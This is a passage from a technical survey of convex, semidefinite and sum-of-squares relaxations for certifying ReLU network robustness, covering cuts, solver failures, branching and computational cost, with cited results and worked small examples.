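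The limit also applies to some verifiers that start from a dual problem. One such method multiplies each error h − max(z, 0) by a constant and adds the results to the objective, without first relaxing the ReLU. Salman and colleagues proved that this method's best bound equals the triangle relaxation's bound.

They then spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the triangle relaxation to optimality on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The resulting lower bounds on the smallest perturbation that changes a label were only slightly better than those from a fast linear method. PGD attacks needed perturbations 1.5 to 5 times larger than the proven bound. Weak attacks could explain some of that difference, but there was also a large gap between the certified error and the exact answers from a mixed-integer solver.

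The degree-one relaxation is outside this framework because its matrix condition relates variables that the framework keeps separate. A single unit with two inputs shows the difference. Let h = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), with both inputs between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the pre-activation is 0 and the triangle allows any output from 0 to 1. In the degree-one relaxation, the box constraints force **x**₁ = **e** and **x**₂ = −**e** at this point. Their sum, the pre-activation vector **z**, is then zero, so the output must be 0. In a network of any depth, all the vectors are collinear with **e** at every corner of the input box, so the relaxation allows only the true output there.

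Without activation bounds, being outside the barrier does not guarantee a better bound, as the single unit on [−2.5, 0.5] showed.

Linear methods can overcome the barrier too. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* still relaxes one unit at a time, but it relaxes the unit's output as a function of all its inputs, so it also excludes the false outputs at the corner above. A fast propagation algorithm based on this relaxation outperformed the strongest possible algorithm within the barrier.

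### What linear relaxations can express

We could also hope to train networks that avoid the problem, by finding weights for which a relaxation is exact. For the triangle relaxation, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that this is impossible even for some very simple functions. No finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) in such a way that the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds, although one ReLU is enough to compute the function:

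max(x, y) = y + max(x − y, 0).

When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the triangle bound for this network is 2 and the true maximum is 1. By our calculation, the degree-one bound is √2, because the relaxed output is at most ½(|**x** + **y**| + |**x** − **y**|). The three-unit network from the first section computes the same function, but its degree-one bound is about 1.80. The gap therefore depends partly on how a network computes a function.

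Every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be computed by some network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. Plain interval arithmetic cannot do this for all such functions. Relaxations that treat several units together can be exact for every continuous piecewise linear function of one input, using networks with one hidden layer.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) describes these multi-neuron relaxations. One of them computes the smallest convex set that contains the joint inputs and outputs of a group of up to k units in each layer, and uses the triangle relaxation for the remaining units. If no layer has more than k units, this is the most precise relaxation that works one layer at a time.

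Even that relaxation can be loose with two layers. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let the first layer compute h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(−x, 0). Let the rest of the network compute h₁ + h₂ − |h₁ − h₂|, which takes one more layer of ReLUs. Both h₁ + h₂ and |h₁ − h₂| equal |x|, so the output is always 0. The convex set for the first layer contains the point x = 0, h₁ = h₂ = ½, which is the average of the true points for x = 1 and x = −1. At this point the network's output is 1. The plain degree-one relaxation also gives 1 here, with **x** perpendicular to **e**. Both relaxations are loose because they allow values of h₁ and h₂ that no input produces, and the second layer's constraints don't exclude them.

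### Linear verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Leading verifiers still use linear relaxations and compensate for their looseness by branching. Ueda and colleagues noted in 2025 that semidefinite methods are uncommon among state-of-the-art tools. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes linear bound propagation as highly effective when each input can change independently within a range. The paper reports that it scales to networks with millions of neurons, while full semidefinite relaxations still require too much computation above about ten thousand neurons.

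Linear verifiers do much worse when the input set is a ball. They enclose sets of pre-activations in boxes, and the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues tested three linear verifiers on balls of radius ρ. α-CROWN optimises the slopes of its linear bounds, β-CROWN adds branch and bound, and BICCOS also adds cutting planes. The table gives the share of images each verifier proved robust and the share that survived a PGD attack, which is an upper limit on the share any verifier could prove robust.

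| Network | Survived attack | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, ρ = 1.0 | 50.5% | 1.5% | 39% | 40.5% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, ρ = 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, normally trained, ρ = 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 29.5% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, adversarially trained, ρ = 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% |

The verifiers with branching had 150 seconds per image. Chiu and colleagues ran this comparison to test a competing method that uses ideas from semidefinite relaxations, so they chose a setting where linear verifiers are weak. The results provide little evidence about box-shaped input sets.

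Training has a large effect here too. The first two networks in the table have small Lipschitz constants, so their outputs change slowly as the input changes. On the second, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the weight matrices certifies 77% of the images, although none of the three linear verifiers certifies any. On the other two networks, this method certifies nothing.

### When the solver fails

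The relaxation gap would remain even with a perfect solver. A solver can also fail to find the relaxation's optimum, and this becomes common in deep networks.

The usual solvers are interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive. They therefore rely on strict feasibility, which means that at least one allowed matrix has only positive eigenvalues. The margin that Ueda and colleagues computed is the largest λ for which some allowed matrix has all its eigenvalues at or above λ.

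On MNIST, the average λ fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight, and vanished at ten. These computations finished 98% of the time with eight layers, 18% with ten and 2% with twelve.

Ueda and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that if a unit's upper activation bound is zero, the quadratic form of that bound forces the unit's diagonal entry in the matrix to be zero, so the matrix cannot have only positive eigenvalues. But their preprocessing removes every unit whose computed upper bound is zero. Any inactive unit it misses has a positive computed bound, so the argument does not apply to that unit.

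The second explanation is a theorem that limits λ when some unit has very small weights and bias. The theorem does not explain the steady decline, because the limit for a given layer usually grows with depth. Rescaling the weights to remove small values also barely helped.

Ueda and colleagues removed constraints one group at a time and found that the ReLU equations and the upper activation bounds had the strongest effect on λ. They then tried five remedies on full-size MNIST images, with 50 problems at each depth. Two worked well: removing all activation bounds on hidden units, and allowing each ReLU equation an error of up to 0.01.

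| Layers | Original relaxation solved | Activation bounds removed | ReLU equations loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% | 78% |
| 16 | 0% | 66% | 24% |

Across depths from 2 to 16 layers, the original relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues failed on 41% of the problems, and removing the activation bounds solved 88% of those. The other three remedies were two ways of rescaling the program and one that replaced the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. None of these three helped much at ten layers or more.

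Removing the bounds may not work by restoring strict feasibility. In the smaller test problems, λ was still zero up to numerical error with twelve layers and no bounds, yet the solver succeeded on every twelve-layer problem in the main experiment.

The evidence from benchmark networks is also thin. Ueda and colleagues tested one problem on each of four networks and concluded that all four were affected. But two of them, both with two layers, had positive values of λ, larger than the average for the two-layer networks the solver had handled without trouble.

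Ueda and colleagues call the activation bounds harmful, since removing them made little difference to the relaxation's optimum. But they could measure this difference only on problems that every method solved, which left out almost all the networks with ten or more layers. Chiu and colleagues disagree, citing earlier experiments to say that tight bounds on hidden units are critical in deep networks. The chain of ReLUs on [−3, 1] supports this second view. With ten ReLUs, the relaxation gives the true maximum of 1 with activation bounds and about 1.77 without them.

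## Which extra constraints tighten it without raising the degree?

A valid cut is a constraint that every true solution satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation violate. If a cut is linear in the entries of the moment matrix, a solver can add it without making the matrix larger. The activation bound h(u − h) ≥ 0 is one example. Multiplying pairs of linear constraints produces stronger cuts. Imposing all these products gives the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which has been exact on most of the small random networks tested so far. The earlier hardness results imply that it is still loose on some networks unless P = NP. Verifiers can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem, but the number of parts can grow exponentially.

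### Triangle cuts and one matrix per layer

Even for a single unit, the plain relaxation can allow points above the upper edge of the triangle. In 2021, Batten and colleagues added that edge as a linear constraint on each undecided unit:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The cut excludes all such points, whereas the activation bound on h does not exclude all of them when the interval is centred above zero. With this cut on every unit, the semidefinite relaxation is at least as tight as the triangle relaxation with the same bounds.

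Batten and colleagues also replaced the single large matrix with smaller ones, a construction described in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023). Each ReLU equation involves only two adjacent layers, so each pair of adjacent layers gets its own matrix, built from the constant 1 and the values in those two layers. Neighbouring matrices must agree on the layer they share. For a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 100 units, the single matrix has 1,585 rows, while the largest of the smaller ones has 885. The smaller matrices give the same bound as the single one, so any improvement in tightness comes from the triangle cuts.

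Linear cuts can also involve a unit's individual inputs. For the earlier objective max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the plain relaxation gives 2.41, while the true maximum is 2. Since x₁ is at most 1, h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. These inequalities add up to h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so including them makes the bound exact. They belong to the family of linear constraints that *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* uses.

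### Products of linear constraints

The reformulation-linearisation technique builds linear cuts from products of linear inequalities. If two linear expressions are nonnegative at every true solution, so is their product. Expanding the product gives an inequality in the squares and products of the variables, and replacing each of these with its matrix entry makes the inequality linear.

A ReLU with input z in [−2, 0] and output h satisfies the linear constraints h ≥ 0 and −z ≥ 0, so it also satisfies their product, −zh ≥ 0. The plain relaxation reaches its loose bound of ¼ on h at a matrix with z = −½ and h = ¼. This matrix satisfies both linear constraints but violates the product constraint, because its entry for zh is also ¼.

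The plain relaxation allows this matrix because the two linear constraints apply only to averages. The matrix averages the pairs z = 1, h = 1 and z = −1, h = 0, with weights ¼ and ¾. The first pair violates −z ≥ 0 and is the only one with positive h, so the average of −zh is negative. A product cut restricts how two quantities vary together, which the two original constraints cannot do.

The cut −zh ≥ 0 closes the gap on this interval. Since zh = h² for a ReLU, the cut forces the entry for h² to be at most 0, so h must be 0. On a general interval [l, u], multiplying h ≥ 0 by u − z ≥ 0 and making the same substitution gives the activation bound h² ≤ uh.

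A second product gives a matching bound on the other side. Write g for h − z, which equals max(−z, 0) and is called the negative part of z. The product of g ≥ 0 and z − l ≥ 0 becomes g² ≤ |l|g, because gh = 0. For an undecided unit, the two products together imply the triangle's upper edge:

1 − h/u − g/|l| = (1 − h/u − g/|l|)² + h(u − h)/u² + g(|l| − g)/l² − 2gh/(u|l|).

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the left side is too. Multiplying this inequality by u|l| and substituting h − z for g gives the triangle cut. We derived this identity and did the calculations for the small examples in this section ourselves. With both products, the relaxation of a single undecided unit allows exactly the triangle in the plane of z and h, so it is exact for every linear objective in z and h.

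Products can also combine constraints on different units. In the two-unit example, the matrix that attains the bound of 2.41 has g₁g₂ ≈ −0.21. The cut g₁g₂ ≥ 0 excludes this matrix, and because no other matrix attains 2.41, the cut lowers the bound.

A program's m linear inequalities have m(m − 1)/2 pairwise products, far too many to include for a large network. Lan, Lomuscio and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, therefore use one matrix per pair of layers and add product cuts in stages. They report that, on networks trained on MNIST, the share of cases certified robust rose from 35% to 70% with about 1,000 nodes and from 0% to 82% with about 10,000.

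### DeepSDP's constraints between pairs of units

DeepSDP's slope constraint for two units is also a valid cut:

(h₂ − h₁)(h₂ − h₁ − z₂ + z₁) ≤ 0.

In the vector picture, this places **h**₂ − **h**₁ in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to **z**₂ − **z**₁. Two hidden vectors therefore cannot be farther apart than their pre-activation vectors.

This cut can remove a large gap when a network contains similar units with opposite output weights. In an earlier example, the network computed |z| twice on [−1, 1] and subtracted one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but the plain relaxation gives 1 because the two copies can take different values in it. If two units have the same pre-activation, the pairwise constraint becomes |**h**₂ − **h**₁|² ≤ 0, so their outputs must be equal. With this constraint on both pairs of duplicate units, the relaxation gives 0.

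We can also write the pairwise constraint with negative parts. Since h₁g₁ and h₂g₂ are zero, expanding it gives

h₁g₂ + h₂g₁ ≥ 0.

Brown and colleagues replace this with two constraints, h₁g₂ ≥ 0 and h₂g₁ ≥ 0, and call the resulting program equivalent to DeepSDP. Both products are always nonnegative for a true solution, so the change affects only the relaxation, where one product can be negative while the sum is not.

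The chain h₁ = max(x, 0), h₂ = max(h₁, 0) on [−3, 1] is an example. Its plain bound is 1.125 and its true maximum is 1. At the matrix that gives 1.125, h₁g₂ is −9/16 and h₂g₁ is 9/16. Their sum is zero, so DeepSDP's constraint allows the matrix and the bound stays at 1.125. The separate constraint h₁g₂ ≥ 0 excludes it. The second ReLU's equation makes h₁g₂ equal to −|**h**₂ − **h**₁|², so the constraint forces **h**₂ = **h**₁ and the bound falls to 1. (A verifier that first recognises the second unit as always active would also avoid this gap.)

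### An exact program over completely positive matrices

The cuts so far each remove some false solutions and leave others. Brown and colleagues looked for a convex program that removes every false solution, then studied what is lost when a solver relaxes it.

They describe each pre-activation by its positive part h and its negative part g. Both are nonnegative, their product is zero, and h − g equals z. They split the inputs into positive and negative parts too, and turn each inequality on the inputs into an equation by adding a nonnegative slack variable. For example, x ≤ 1 becomes x + s = 1 with s ≥ 0. All the variables are now nonnegative. Collect them in a vector v. The program has three kinds of constraint on the matrix of their products:

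- for each linear equation a·v = β, both the equation itself and its square, (a·v)² = β², written in matrix entries;
- for each unit, hg = 0;
- the whole matrix, including the row for the constant 1, is completely positive.

A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of terms yyᵀ in which no vector y has a negative entry. For a positive semidefinite matrix, the entries of y can have either sign.

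Brown and colleagues prove that this program is exact by applying a 2009 theorem of Burer, but there is also a short direct argument. Write the matrix as a sum of terms yyᵀ and scale each y so that its entry for the constant is 1. The matrix is then a weighted average of the products at several candidate solutions, with weights that add up to 1. (Terms whose entry for the constant is 0 can't be scaled, but they add nothing to the output because the inputs are bounded.)

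For each linear equation, the average of a·v is β and the average of (a·v)² is β², so a·v has zero variance and every candidate satisfies the equation. For each unit, the average of hg is zero. Since no candidate has a negative h or g, hg is zero for every candidate. Every candidate is therefore a genuine input with the values that the network computes from it. The program's objective is an average of true outputs, so it cannot exceed the true maximum.

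Verification remains hard. Even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, as Zhang and colleagues note. All the difficulty comes from the complete positivity condition, since the other constraints are linear.

An exact program can have a solution with rank greater than one. Brown and colleagues solved a relaxation of their program on a network with two inputs and found an optimal matrix of rank four. Its four terms correspond to the four corners of the input square, which are all optimal inputs. The bound was exact up to solver error, but the relaxation would not be tight under Zhang's stricter definition.

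### The doubly nonnegative relaxation

Every completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Requiring only these two properties gives the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which is a semidefinite program. The two properties imply complete positivity only for matrices with up to four rows.

The zero-variance step of the exactness argument requires only positive semidefiniteness, so every term still satisfies the linear equations. But the terms can now contain negative numbers, so errors in the ReLU equation can again cancel between terms.

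Each entry of the matrix stands for a product of two nonnegative variables, so requiring the entries to be nonnegative imposes all the pairwise product constraints on these variables. These include g₁g₂ ≥ 0 from the two-unit example, both halves of DeepSDP's pairwise constraint, and the products of the inequalities that define the input set. Brown and colleagues prove that multiplying other pairs of inequalities from the program doesn't tighten the relaxation any further.

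With one hidden layer and a box of inputs, the relaxation also implies the activation bounds. In this case, u − z is a sum of input slacks with nonnegative weights, so h(u − z) ≥ 0 follows from the products of h with those slacks. The bound on g follows in the same way, so the relaxation is never looser than the triangle relaxation on such a network.

Brown and colleagues tested the doubly nonnegative relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output. They drew the weights and biases uniformly from −1 to 1 and let each input range over [−1, 0.1]. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was often exact. Batten and colleagues' relaxation and DeepSDP were sometimes exact, and Raghunathan and colleagues' relaxation never was. The median errors of these other three relaxations were orders of magnitude larger.

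They then removed one group of constraints at a time. Without the requirement that entries be nonnegative, the relative errors ranged from 243 to 51,000, so the bounds were useless. Without the squared equations that link consecutive layers, the errors ranged from 63 to 40,000. Removing the linear input equations had the least effect, and some of the bounds were still exact.

The first result is weaker evidence about other relaxations than its size suggests. Brown and colleagues write the input box as linear inequalities, so only the products of slacks limit the squares of the inputs. Without those products, the program is the plain relaxation with a linear box, which has no finite bound for almost all random output weights. The reported errors therefore probably reflect where the solver stopped. Raghunathan and colleagues' relaxation avoids this failure with its quadratic box constraint,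 which is itself a product of two linear constraints. The direct comparison between complete relaxations is better evidence of how much the remaining products help.

### A low-rank solver from 2026

Most of the computation needed to solve this relaxation comes from its matrix, which has two rows for each neuron, one for each slack variable, and one for the constant. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this computation by writing the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This is a Burer–Monteiro factorisation, which other researchers had already applied to the standard semidefinite relaxation. For the networks in the test above, the matrix has 31 rows and 496 distinct entries, while Y has 62 entries.

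The factorised problem is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. In a maximisation, the value of such a solution is below the relaxation's optimum, and perhaps below the network's true maximum. The value is a valid upper bound only if the solver can prove that the solution is globally optimal for the relaxation.

The proof consists of a multiplier for each constraint and a positive semidefinite matrix S for the squares. In many applications, the local solution determines the multipliers uniquely. The solver can then compute S from a linear system, and a negative eigenvalue of S proves that the solution is not optimal. In the doubly nonnegative relaxation, many matrix entries are zero at the solution, so many constraints are active at once and the multipliers are not unique. The solver may return multipliers that give an S with a negative eigenvalue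 even though other multipliers would prove optimality.

Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid sets of multipliers for the one that maximises the smallest eigenvalue of S. If that eigenvalue is nonnegative, the bound is proved. The search is convex, but in their experiments it is a semidefinite program with a matrix as large as the original one. So the factorisation makes it faster to find a solution, but proving the bound still requires a full-size semidefinite program. They note that the search could stop early because any valid certificate is enough, and leave a faster method to future work.

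The factorised solver's bound matched the exact value on 95 of 100 random networks with the same design as those in Brown and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues also tried wider networks with one hidden layer and deeper ones with four units per layer, testing 100 random instances of each design. The relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances. The factorised solver reached the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the design, and the procedure never certified a suboptimal solution.

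All these networks have two inputs and random weights, so they are weak evidence about image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues say it remains open whether the relaxation is often exact on larger, trained networks. Their timing test used other toy networks, with k hidden layers of k units and a single allowed input. The standard solver ran out of memory at k = 11 (121 hidden units), while the time for the factorised solve grew much more slowly.

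### Splitting intervals inside the network

The cuts so far leave one kind of error that no convex constraint can remove completely. Let t be any linear combination of the variables, and let s be the combination of matrix entries that stands for t². Positive semidefiniteness gives s ≥ t², but a true solution also satisfies s ≤ t², and the set of points below a parabola is not convex. If t lies between a and b, the best convex substitute is the chord of the parabola:

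s ≤ (a + b)t − ab.

For an input t in [a, b], the quadratic box constraint is t² ≤ (a + b)t − ab. The right side is the chord of the parabola t² between a and b. The chord exceeds the parabola by at most (b − a)²/4, so halving the interval reduces the largest possible error to a quarter.

Ma and Sojoudi's non-convex cuts, proposed in 2020, use this fact. As Brown and colleagues describe the method, it divides the range of a quantity, such as a hidden unit's output h, into several pieces and solves one semidefinite program for each. The program for the piece between a and b includes the chord constraint (b − h)(h − a) ≥ 0. The largest of the answers is a valid bound for the whole problem. Using more pieces gives a better approximation of the non-convex constraint h² = H, where H is the matrix entry for h².

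Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio showed that one direction per unit is enough. Let a unit's weight vector be w. The quadratic part of its ReLU equation is h² − h(w·x), whose only nonzero eigenvalues are

½(1 + √(1 + |w|²)) and ½(1 − √(1 + |w|²)).

The product h(h − z) can be written as a positive multiple of one square minus a positive multiple of another, t². The relaxation can overstate both squares, but overstating the first does no harm. If the matrix entry s for t² is correct, the values of z and h in the top row of the matrix satisfy h(h − z) ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this gives h = max(z, 0). So the relaxation is exact if s = t² for every unit.

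Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio replace the constraint s = t² with an upper bound on s, given by the chord of t² over the range of t. For a single unit with input z in [−2.5, 0.5] and output h, t is 0.92z + 0.38h. The matrix that gives the loose bound of 0.5625 has t = 0.33 and s = 1.33, but the chord limits s to at most 0.96, so the cut excludes this matrix. Their program also includes the triangle cuts and uses one matrix per pair of layers.

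If the bound is still too loose, the algorithm branches. It finds the unit with the largest product of s − t² and the size of its negative eigenvalue, halves that unit's interval for t, and solves a semidefinite program for each half. A split never loosens the bound, and the error in each chord approaches zero as its interval shrinks, so in principle the bound can reach the exact value. But halving every interval once in a network with n units produces 2ⁿ programs. The algorithm stops as soon as the bound proves the property, and users can limit the number of splits.

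For each network, the table shows the share of the first 100 test images that the method and others verified as robust. "Standard" is the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, and β-CROWN is a linear verifier with branching. The first four networks classify MNIST digits and the last classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Network | Survived attack | Standard | With triangle cuts | With eigenvector cuts and branching | β-CROWN |
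|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, adversarially trained | 94% | 82% | 91% | 92% | 88% |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 | 91% | 52% | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| 8 hidden layers of 100 | 86% | 22% | 35% | 47% | 69% |
| 5 hidden layers of 200 | 96% | 76% | 92% | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 hidden layers of 20 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 17% |

On all five networks, adding the triangle cuts helped at least as much as then adding eigenvector cuts and branching. Even with all three, the semidefinite method performed much worse than β-CROWN on the network with eight hidden layers. With branching, the semidefinite method took 10 to 90 minutes per image. β-CROWN took less than eight minutes on each network, and only 0.3 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network, but it ran on a graphics processor.

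Product cuts may do better on the deepest network. Lan and colleagues (2022) reported that they raised the share of images verified from 35% to 70% on a network with about 1,000 nodes. The 35% matches the triangle-cut result in the table, so this may be the same network. If so, product cuts without branching verified more images than eigenvector cuts with branching, and about as many as β-CROWN. Lan and colleagues (2023) did not include product cuts in their comparison.

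### Splitting the input set

A verifier can also divide the input box into smaller boxes, solve the relaxation on each and take the largest resulting bound. Anderson and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, this never makes the semidefinite bound looser. They choose which input to split using an upper bound on the relaxation gap that grows with the largest absolute value any input can take. But this bound does not shrink to zero when a box shrinks around a point other than the origin, so it doesn't show that repeated splitting closes the gap.

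The vector picture does show this for one hidden layer. If input j ranges over an interval of half-width ρⱼ, its vector **x**ⱼ lies within ρⱼ of the line through **e**. The pre-activation vector **z**ᵢ therefore lies within Rᵢ = Σ|wᵢⱼ|ρⱼ of that line, so its length exceeds the absolute value of its projection by at most Rᵢ. The largest output that the relaxation allows for the unit is ½(**e**·**z**ᵢ + |**z**ᵢ|), which is at most Rᵢ/2 above the true output for the input values in the matrix's top row. Adding up the units with positive output weights cᵢ gives

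gap ≤ ½ Σ cᵢRᵢ.

Units with negative output weights add nothing, because the relaxation never allows an output below the true one for those input values.

Splitting every input's interval into k equal parts divides every Rᵢ by k, and so divides this upper bound on the gap by k. The gap tends to zero as k grows, even without activation bounds or other cuts. But with d inputs, there are kᵈ boxes, and each needs its own semidefinite program. Ten parts per input means 100 programs for a network with two inputs, while halving each pixel's range for an MNIST image would take 2⁷⁸⁴ programs.

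## Why do higher degrees cost so much more, and what lowers the cost?

The cuts in the previous section leave the moment matrix at its degree-one size. Raising the degree enlarges the matrix itself. With 100 variables, the degree-two matrix has 5,151 rows instead of 101, and a standard solver would need about 170 terabytes of memory. Researchers have lowered the cost by dividing the matrix into blocks, by using degree two for only a few variables at a time, and by replacing the solver. For the degree-one relaxation, a method called SDP-CROWN avoids the matrix altogether and has verified images on a network with 65,000 neurons. (The sizes and small examples in this section are our own calculations unless a source is named.)

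### How the matrix grows

At order d, the moment matrix has one row for each product of the n variables with degree at most d, including the constant 1. Each such product corresponds to a way of distributing d units of degree among the n variables and one extra slot for unused degree. The matrix therefore has C(n + d, d) rows, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each entry corresponds to the product of two of these products, which has degree at most 2d, so there are C(n + 2d, 2d) distinct moments. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) gives both formulas.

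| Variables | Rows at degree one | Rows at degree two | Moments at degree two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 501,501 | about 42 billion |

With 1,000 variables, one dense degree-two matrix takes about two terabytes in double precision. The deepest network that Raghunathan and colleagues tested has 1,134 variables, so its degree-two matrix would have 644,680 rows.

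The larger matrix also needs many more equations. For a single ReLU, the degree-two rows are 1, z, h, z², zh and h². Multiplying z² by h² gives the same moment as squaring zh, so the program must set two matrix entries equal. Degree one needs no such equations, because each product has only one place in the matrix. With 100 variables, the degree-two matrix has 13,268,976 places for 4,598,126 moments, which requires almost 8.7 million equations.

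The inequalities also take more computation at degree two. A degree-one certificate multiplies each inequality by a single number, while a degree-two certificate multiplies it by a sum of squares, so each inequality needs its own positive semidefinite matrix with n + 1 rows.

### Time and memory

An interior-point solver solves a dense system of linear equations at every step. The system has one unknown for each constraint or one for each moment, depending on how the solver is set up. A system with m unknowns has m² coefficients to store and takes about m³/3 arithmetic operations to solve.

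Consider a network with 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. The plain degree-one relaxation has 201 constraints: one for each input, three for each hidden unit, and one that fixes the top left entry at 1. This gives a system with 201 unknowns, which is trivial to solve. At degree two, the system has about 4.6 million unknowns and takes about 170 terabytes to store. One step would take about a year on a machine that performs a trillion operations per second. The ReLU equations let the solver replace every h² with hz, but this still leaves 4.3 million moments.

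Doubling the number of variables multiplies the time per step by about 8 at degree one and by about 4,000 at degree two. Operator-splitting solvers avoid the huge linear system but often return less accurate solutions.

### Certificates with very long numbers

A solver may be unable to find a fixed-degree certificate in polynomial time even when one exists. Researchers have often concluded that it can, because a fixed degree gives a semidefinite program of polynomial size. Raghavendra and Weitz (2017), in *On the Bit Complexity of Sum-of-Squares Proofs*, describe a counterexample by Ryan O'Donnell. His constraints have small coefficients and low-degree proofs, but those proofs all contain numbers with exponentially many digits. Repeated squaring can produce numbers this long. For example, starting from 2 and squaring 30 times gives a number with over a billion binary digits.

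Raghavendra and Weitz found a condition that guarantees short numbers and checked it for several standard problems, including maximum clique. They also showed that forcing every variable to be 0 or 1 does not guarantee short numbers. Their counterexample has proofs of degree two by their count, but none with short numbers until the degree reaches the order of √n. *Monomial-size vs. Bit-complexity in Sums-of-Squares and Polynomial Calculus* (2021) shows that even a proof with few terms can need long numbers.

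Later results are more favourable. *On the Degree Automatability of Sum-of-Squares Proofs* (2025) identifies systems whose proofs have short numbers at every fixed degree, without the preprocessing that earlier work required. *On the Bit Size of Sum-of-Squares Proofs for Symmetric Formulations* (2025) proves that symmetry does not cause long numbers if the constraints also bound the variables in a suitable algebraic form.

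### Blocks of variables

Batten and colleagues' layer-by-layer matrices use correlative sparsity, a general method that also works at higher degrees. The method links two variables if they occur in the same constraint or if the objective multiplies them. Each set of variables that are all linked to one another then gets its own, smaller moment matrix.

Take a network with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, a first hidden layer h₁ and h₂, and a second hidden layer h₃ and h₄. The ReLU equation of h₁ contains all three inputs, so it links them to each other and to h₁. The equation of h₃ contains h₁ and h₂ and so links those two. No constraint contains both h₃ and h₄. The blocks are therefore

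- x₁, x₂, x₃, h₁, h₂,
- h₁, h₂, h₃,
- h₁, h₂, h₄.

At degree two, these blocks have matrices with 21, 10 and 10 rows instead of one full matrix with 36, and the number of moments falls from 330 to 166.

The saving grows with depth because the size of a block depends on the widths of two neighbouring layers and not on the whole network. In a network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of ten units each, no block has more than 20 variables, so the largest degree-two matrix has 231 rows instead of 5,356. The number of moments falls from about five million to 82,460.

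The first block, however, contains every input. For an image with 784 pixels, that block's degree-two matrix has over 300,000 rows from the inputs alone. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the block version of order 2 is impractical for networks with about 1,000 inputs. Smaller blocks are possible if few undecided units share inputs. The July 2026 tightness theorem of Azuma and colleagues relies on this structure.

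The layer-by-layer matrices lose no tightness at degree one because their links form a chordal graph, in which every cycle of four or more variables has a link between two variables that aren't adjacent in the cycle. If the blocks are positive semidefinite and agree where they overlap, we can therefore fill in the missing entries to make the full matrix positive semidefinite. At degree two, the filled-in entries must also satisfy the equations between repeated moments. This may be impossible, in which case the block bound can be looser than the full-matrix bound.

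Raising the order still brings the block bound to the true maximum if two conditions hold. Each block needs a constraint that bounds the sum of its squared variables. The blocks must also have an ordering in which the variables each block shares with any earlier blocks all lie inside a single earlier block.

In *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) applied this approach to networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units. Their certificates can multiply constraints by each other and by sums of squares whose degree the user chooses. They report significantly tighter bounds at reasonable computing times. To keep the blocks small, they left out DeepSDP's slope constraints between pairs of units, which can link distant layers. Keeping blocks small can therefore loosen the bounds by excluding useful constraints as well as by omitting matrix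 entries.

### Blocks of products

Term sparsity divides the rows of the matrix, which stand for products of variables, instead of dividing the variables. In its simplest form, it keeps the entry for two of these products only if multiplying them gives a term in the polynomial that we want to write as a sum of squares.

This rule can remove an entry that the proof needs. For example,

(1 + 2x − 2x²)² = 1 + 4x − 8x³ + 4x⁴.

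The right side has no x² term, because 4x² and −4x² cancel. The rule therefore sets the matrix entry indexed by 1 and x² to zero. The only other entry that produces x² is the diagonal entry for x, so it must be zero too. In a positive semidefinite matrix, a zero on the diagonal makes its whole row zero, including the entry needed to produce 4x. The reduced program therefore finds no certificate, even though the polynomial is a perfect square.

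Newton and Papachristodoulou warn about this loss in general terms and describe methods that add entries in rounds. In the example, x times x gives x², so the next round restores the missing entry.

### Between degree one and degree two

A relaxation can also use degree two for a few small groups of variables and degree one for everything else. Chen and colleagues built one to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If the correct label's score exceeds another label's by more than εL, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores, no perturbation of size ε can reverse their order.

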